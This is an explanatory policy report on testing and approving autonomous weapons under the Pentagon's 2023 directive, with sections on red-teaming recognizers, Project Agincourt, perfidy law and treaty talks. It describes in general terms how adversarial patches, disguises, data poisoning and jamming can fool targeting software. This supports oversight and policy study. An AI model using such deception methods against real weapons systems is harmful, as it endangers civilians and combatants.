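"Provide sufficient confidence" is the more honest wording, because no test can ensure that a weapon will work. If a recognizer makes no mistakes in n independent trials, the highest error rate p that still fits this result, at 95% confidence, comes from

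(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or roughly p = 3/n

A recognizer that correctly ignores all 300 school buses in a test could therefore still attack one in 100. Testers would need about 3,000 buses, without an error, to lower that figure to one in 1,000. The calculation applies only to buses like those in the test, seen in similar conditions.

Under the new wording, the directive sets no maximum error rate, only a standard of confidence that should fit the possible consequences of attacking the wrong target. That is sensible, since a shot at a bus should have to meet a higher standard than a shot at a foam drone. But it means the officials who approve a weapon also decide how reliable it has to be.

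The phrase "realistic and practicable" also makes explicit the requirement to include countermeasures in tests, which "adaptive adversaries" only implied, and it lets testers leave out tricks that no army could carry out. But they could leave out too much. A tester in 2022 might well have dismissed the idea of covering a strategic bomber with old tires.

Under the directive, a weapon has failed if decoys or spoofing defeat it, even if every part worked as designed. To keep commanders from avoiding failures by never firing, the directive defines minimizing failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". This again lets the Pentagon decide what level is acceptable.

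Human Rights Watch (2023) considered the new version an inadequate response to the risks and found that it did not radically change the old policy. The Arms Control Association thought the Pentagon intended it to make development easier by clarifying how a weapon gets approved. Both readings fit the text, because the testing requirements are more detailed than in 2012, but the directive also makes it clearer how a developer can meet them.

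### From test results to approval

The directive requires verification and validation, which check whether the hardware and software work as their designers intended and whether the design suits the task. It also requires developmental tests, which measure the weapon's performance while engineers are still working on it, and later operational tests, which measure its performance with troops in realistic conditions. DOT&E, the test office that also assesses missile defense, oversees the standards for operational tests.

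Testers must also confirm that a weapon's AI can learn quickly from new data, but the directive sets no limit in days. In the model of trucks repainted every 30 days, a recognizer that relearns in 20 days is up to date only half as much of the time as one that relearns in 10, yet either could count as "rapidly reprogrammed".

An autonomous weapon that isn't exempt needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before it is fielded, or made available for use. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The head of research joins them for the first and the head of acquisition for the second.

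Before development, reviewers check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that the test plans cover possible enemy actions. Before fielding, they check the results of those tests. They also check that lawyers have reviewed the weapon, that operators can understand and switch off its functions, and that someone will monitor changes in its surroundings or data.

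Outsiders know little about how strict these reviews are. According to DefenseScoop (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson said in March 2019 that no weapon had yet needed a review. Officials have since been less forthcoming. The 2019 statement may mean that developers avoided designs that would need a review or fitted their weapons into the exemptions.

In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. The 2012 version did not allow the legal review to be waived. The 2023 version omits that exception but requires legal reviews in a separate section that the waiver does not cover. AGORA, a database of AI laws and bills, lists a provision requiring the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days of any waiver, with the reasons and expected duration. Part of the notice could be classified.

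### Weapons that skip the senior review

Some weapons are exempt from the senior review but must still meet the testing requirements. The best-known exemption covers guns such as Phalanx and C-RAM, when used under supervision for local defense against sudden or massed attacks. An operator must be able to stop the weapon, and it may select only materiel as targets. A crewed aircraft counts as materiel, so that limit would not have protected the Tornado's crew.

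The 2023 version extended this exemption to networked defenses that stand away from the base or ship they protect, and to weapons that defend drones and other uncrewed vehicles. The flight-path signal that justifies automatic fire at short range becomes weaker as the defended area grows, because more aircraft cross that area and an attacker has more room to turn.

Semi-autonomous weapons are also exempt. An operator chooses the individual target or a "specific target group", such as one particular formation of tanks, and software may handle the remaining steps. A type of tank does not count as a specific group. The next table applies the definitions to cases like those in earlier sections, as if the US military were proposing each weapon today.

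| Weapon or system | Treatment under the 2023 directive |
|---|---|
| Influence mine | The directive does not apply to mines |
| Gun that defends a crewed ship from missiles, with an operator able to stop it | Tests, but no senior review |
| Drone that attacks a truck an operator has chosen | Semi-autonomous: tests, but no senior review |
| The same drone, searching a road for any army truck | Tests and two senior reviews |
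| Interceptor that picks the warhead from a cluster an operator has chosen | Probably semi-autonomous: tests, but no senior review |
| Program that lists suspected militants for people to approve | Not an autonomous weapon by itself |

These categories depend on what a person decides, not on how easily an opponent can change the signal. The interceptor may have to find a warhead among identical balloons, which is about the hardest recognition task in any of these cases, but it probably avoids the senior review because a person chose the cluster.

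### When the opponent changes but the weapon does not

Senior officials approve a weapon for particular conditions, including the countermeasures its developers expected. A modified version needs both reviews again if it will face countermeasures substantially different from those the approval covered. The directive treats an opponent's behavior as part of the weapon's specification, which few procurement rules do.

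However, the rule refers to modified versions of a weapon. If Russia repaints its trucks and the drone's software stays the same, the text does not clearly require a new senior review. The military still has a duty to monitor the weapon and to test it further when its surroundings change. But someone has to notice the change, which is hard because missed targets leave little evidence.

Retraining the software modifies the weapon, so it may lead to more tests and perhaps another review. The old software remains out of date until these are finished. In the example with 10 days of relearning and a new paint scheme every 30 days, adding 15 days of tests would reduce the time the recognizer is current from 67% to 17%. Officials can limit the delay by approving a range of updates in advance, such as any retraining on new paint that keeps the same class of targets. This advance approval should not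 cover an update that lowers the threshold for calling something an army truck, because it exposes more civilian vehicles to attack.

Some evidence suggests that monitoring is uncertain in practice. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The office surveyed officials working on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project once it was in use, and six had identified risks in using theirs in operations.

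Ten projects are a small sample, not all of them are weapons, and some were at an early stage, when an official may reasonably not know. The staffing figures are stronger evidence. The office that helps teach the Pentagon's guidelines for responsible AI had permission to hire 10 people in 2023 but had filled only three posts by February 2026, and the auditors thought it was unlikely to fill the rest.

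### Someone has to play the opponent

A countermeasure test needs a red team, a group of people who try to defeat the weapon. The test's result depends on what the red team may know and change. A white-box attacker has the recognizer's internal weights, while a black-box attacker can only give it inputs and observe its outputs. Testers also limit the changes, for example to one printed patch or to paint that a crew could apply in a day.

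DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, studied such attacks from about 2020 to 2024 in its Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) program. Some teams developed defenses, while others built attacks and ways to compare them. A software testbed called Armory let them run the same attack on different recognizers, with fixed rules about what the attacker knew and how large the changes could be. The scenarios included overhead photographs with patches and simulated street scenes.

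GARD's main public results are tools and data. Besides Armory, these include a library of attacks and defenses and a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches in public places. The photographs are useful because they vary in distance, angle and light, which simulations represent imperfectly. But these experiments mostly tested research recognizers trained on public images, so they do not establish how well any fielded weapon resists deception. Opponents can also download the same tools.

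A newer DARPA program, SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), tests attacks on whole systems rather than datasets. Its red team is supposed to attack ground and air vehicles that use AI, in exercises that resemble operations. It can combine altered objects with corrupted training data, computer intrusion and electronic warfare. This is closer to what a real opponent would do, since jamming a drone's link may force it to rely on a camera that a painted pattern can deceive. No results appear to be public, which is understandable because a list of successful attacks would help an enemy.

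Even a good red team can produce a misleading score if its attacks stay the same. Let aᵢ be the share of targets that a recognizer finds when the opponent uses countermeasure i, and qᵢ the share of the test devoted to that countermeasure. The test then measures an average, while an opponent who knows the results can choose the minimum:

test score = Σ qᵢaᵢ  
score against an informed opponent = min aᵢ

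Suppose testers disguise missile launchers in ten ways, using each disguise equally often. The weapon's recognizer finds 90% of the launchers under nine of the disguises and 40% under the tenth, so its average is 85%. An opponent who captures the recognizer can run the same experiment and then use only the tenth disguise. The army that fielded the weapon would then find 40% of the launchers instead of the 85% it expected.

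The opponent can also invent an eleventh countermeasure, as Xie and colleagues did when they redesigned their umbrella patterns to get past PercepGuard. If testing had stopped after the first round, PercepGuard would have looked moderately useful. Drones are especially easy for an opponent to study because they crash in its territory, where it can examine each one for as long as it likes.

A more informative test would give the red team a copy of the weapon, let it revise its attacks after each attempt, and record how much time and money it needed to succeed. Unlike an average score, the result would indicate how difficult it is to hide or fake signals. It would only be an estimate, since a red team with six weeks may miss what an enemy finds in a year. Testers should repeat the exercise after the weapon has been in use, with people who did not work on the earlier rounds.

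### Faster fielding under Project Agincourt

In September 2026 the Pentagon started to reorganize how it buys and tests uncrewed weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created a small organization, Project Agincourt, to prepare an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 1, 2027. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the project will also try a way of buying weapons that brings operators, developers and manufacturers together and emphasizes rapid testing and deployment.

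The same article names the Pentagon's office for unmanned systems as the one to watch for developmental testing, and a joint task force for operational testing, training and deployment. Having one body handle the last three could shorten relearning time considerably. A unit that sees its drones fly past striped trucks could test a new version the following week. But people under pressure to deploy a weapon would also judge whether it was ready.

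A provision found only in the Senate's version of the annual defense bill would go further and give a similar command its own authority over operational tests. It was unclear whether the provision would become law. The 2023 directive assigns DOT&E to set test standards and evaluate the weapons it oversees. How much independence the new arrangement preserves will depend on whether the updated directive keeps DOT&E in that role.

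*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a schedule that the project's leaders issued on November 30. It sets dates for creating robotics careers, consulting Congress and nominating a commander by January 7, 2027. None of the milestones Vincent reports concerns testing. If Congress does not pass the necessary legislation, the memo allows the defense secretary to delegate powers he already has. So far, these plans have changed who will run the tests, but there has been no public change in the countermeasures a weapon has to withstand.

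A separate memo on counter-drone weapons does affect how the military uses test results. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, Hegseth told officials on September 28 to accept results from other services and agencies, and to grant interim approvals when tests point to low or manageable risk. A service may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. Commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth later issued a corrected copy of the memo.

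Treating delay as a risk is reasonable, particularly for cheap interceptors, because a shot at a decoy costs little and a missed drone can kill. Sharing results also avoids repeating identical tests, but it is hard to decide which tests are identical. A sensor that recognized one army's drones may fail against another army's, even if the sensor and its official use are unchanged. This rule will give much better protection if approvers treat a new opponent as a material change instead of looking only at the hardware.

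### Lawful disguise and perfidy

The law of war lets armies deceive each other's machines in most of the ways these cases describe. Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, permits ruses and gives camouflage and decoys as examples. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it also treats ruses as lawful. Striped trucks, tires on bombers, dummy gunners and foam drones are all ruses because they make a lawful target hard to find or make something else look like one.

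Perfidy is different because it exploits the protection that the law gives to civilians, the wounded and others. The protocol defines it as leading an enemy to believe that the law entitles someone to protection, intending to betray that belief. It forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy this way. For example, a soldier who pretends to surrender and then shoots commits perfidy.

| Countermeasure | Likely legal position | Reason |
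|---|---|---|
| Pattern that makes software miss an army truck | Lawful ruse | It works as camouflage and claims no legal protection |
| Wooden missile launcher | Lawful ruse | It imitates a lawful target |
| Enemy aircraft answering IFF with a captured key | Usually a lawful ruse | Being on the same side is not a protected status in the law of war |
| Soldiers attacking from a vehicle marked as an ambulance | Perfidy if they kill, injure or capture someone | They exploit the protection of medical vehicles |
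| Attack from an army truck with a pattern that software reads as "ambulance" | Unsettled | People would see an army truck, but the software would not |

An army may not misuse the red cross emblem, even when it attacks nobody. A supply truck painted as a bakery van is a harder case, because if its crew only wants to get past drones and attacks nobody, the disguise does not meet the treaty's definition of forbidden perfidy as lawyers usually read it. But once the opposing army discovers that bakery vans carry ammunition, real bakers are in more danger. Rules for the sea and air are stricter in places. The San Remo Manual forbids military aircraft to pretend to be civilian at any time, so a military aircraft that transmits an airliner's transponder code breaks that rule before it fires.

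The last row of the table matters most for recognizers. One argument is that software has no beliefs, so nobody can betray its confidence. The other is that commanders rely on the software's output, so a false "ambulance" label deceives them. The second argument seems more persuasive if the designer deliberately chose the label "ambulance", since the trick works only because the other side respects medical vehicles. Intent would be hard to prove, though, because a pattern computed only to lower the score for "truck" may raise the score for "bus" by accident.

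### Responsibility for civilians a fooled weapon harms

An attacker still has duties when its opponent uses deception. The protocol requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to cancel the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not. The side using decoys must also take feasible precautions to protect civilians under its control. An army that put a wooden launcher in a schoolyard to attract missiles could share responsibility for the resulting harm with the army that fired.

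Criminal guilt is harder to establish because war crimes such as attacking civilians generally require intent or knowledge, which a deceived commander does not have. A state can owe compensation when its forces break the law, but a reasonable mistake may be lawful. If forces attack a bus that a recognizer mistook for a launcher, the victims' families might therefore have nobody to hold legally liable.

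Test and monitoring records can change this. The first commander to use a weapon may not know that it mistakes buses for launchers. If an investigation then traces an error to this confusion, the next commander can no longer claim ignorance, and continuing to use the weapon on a road with buses starts to look reckless. Armies therefore have a legal reason to keep good records of errors, but also a motive not to look for them.

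The 2023 directive requires everyone who authorizes, directs or operates such weapons to take appropriate care and follow the law of war. According to an introduction to an assessment of NSPM-11 by Nguyen and Horowitz, of the Council on Foreign Relations, the memorandum places accountability for AI in the military chain of command and gives external regulators no role. This arrangement fits how armies already work and identifies who has to answer for a decision. Its weakness is that the military would be investigating its own weapons, often with evidence only it holds.

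### The Red Cross proposal and the treaty talks

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, wants limits that do not depend on each army's judgment. In May 2021, it recommended banning autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot adequately predict, and those that target people. It would restrict the rest, for example to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, and to places without civilians. It would also limit how long and over what area they operate, and require that a person be able to intervene.

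The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) repeats an earlier concern that users will probably not know who or what a weapon will strike, or when and where. An opponent who changes the signals a weapon relies on makes this worse, because the owner's predictions are based on tests with the old signals.

Limiting targets to objects that are military by nature avoids having to judge whether an object's current use makes it military. A tank remains military wherever it is parked, unlike a tanker, whose status can change when it joins a convoy. But a recognizer can still mistake a covered tractor for a tank. Limiting where the system may be used helps with such errors. The lower threshold that flagged 95 civilian vehicles on the shared road would flag none on a closed military road, even if the opponent had defeated every signal the recognizer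 used.

Governments have discussed such rules for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on weapons that are indiscriminate or cause excessive injury. Its parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. A group of government experts finished a three-year round of talks in September 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), 76 states supported negotiating binding rules, including a majority of the treaty's parties (70).

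The experts' final report affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgment. But the text lost its references to predictability and reliability after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes. Glavcom, a Ukrainian news site, cites a Washington Post report that the US and Russian delegations also removed a requirement that a person check AI-identified targets before a strike. That account comes from three unnamed sources describing closed meetings. Human Rights Watch independently describes the loss of the references, but not the change to human checks.

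The treaty's review conference ended on November 21 without a mandate to negotiate binding rules. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, had proposed one (NetNewsLedger, *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules*, 2026). Instead, the experts have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity, noting that 163 states had supported negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee a month earlier.

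The agreement creates no new restrictions, so a US developer in December 2026 still has to satisfy the existing law of war and the Pentagon's directive. Negotiators in the treaty talks may take until 2028 to decide what kind of document they are writing.

### Military objections to fixed limits

Armed forces have serious reasons to resist permanent limits on what a weapon may recognize by itself. The most practical reason is jamming, because if a person must confirm every target, an opponent can disable the weapon by cutting its radio link. The ICRC's approach partly addresses this problem, since it would still let a weapon attack tanks on its own in an area without civilians. It would not help against infantry, or against supply trucks on a highway that civilians also use.

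An opponent can also exploit a known limit. If autonomous weapons may attack only tanks and other purpose-built military vehicles, an army can move its ammunition in ordinary vans. This would hide the ammunition easily, and it would put other van drivers at risk from weapons that people still control. A flexible standard such as the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment" is harder to exploit because the opponent can't be sure what it allows, but that uncertainty also means outsiders can't easily tell when a commander has violated it.

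Compliance with a treaty would also be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but a drone that requires an operator's approval may look exactly like one that doesn't, and a software update can remove the requirement. A country that kept to the limits could end up fighting one that only claimed to. This is a good reason not to expect a treaty to prevent all cheating, but a weaker reason to have no rules at all, since the law of war already contains many duties that inspectors can't check in advance, such as the duty to verify a target.

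Some supporters of autonomy add that machines could harm fewer civilians than people do. NSPM-11 mentions precise operations that minimize such harm, and human pilots of short-range drones have killed hundreds of civilians in Ukraine. Whether a machine would do better depends on the target and the location. It might recognize tanks more consistently than a tired pilot, but be unable to tell a fighter from a farmer carrying the same borrowed phone. Comparing the two would require error rates for both under the same countermeasures, which no military has published.

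The case for a fixed limit is strongest for weapons that target people, because a person is usually a lawful target for what they do or which group they belong to, and a sensor can only infer either. Such a ban might also change little about how armies fight at present. Al-Monitor (2026) reported in August that, according to experts, no use of a fully autonomous weapon to target people directly had yet been confirmed. Military planners could reply that they may need such weapons in a future war, when jamming is heavier and an enemy has already fielded its own.
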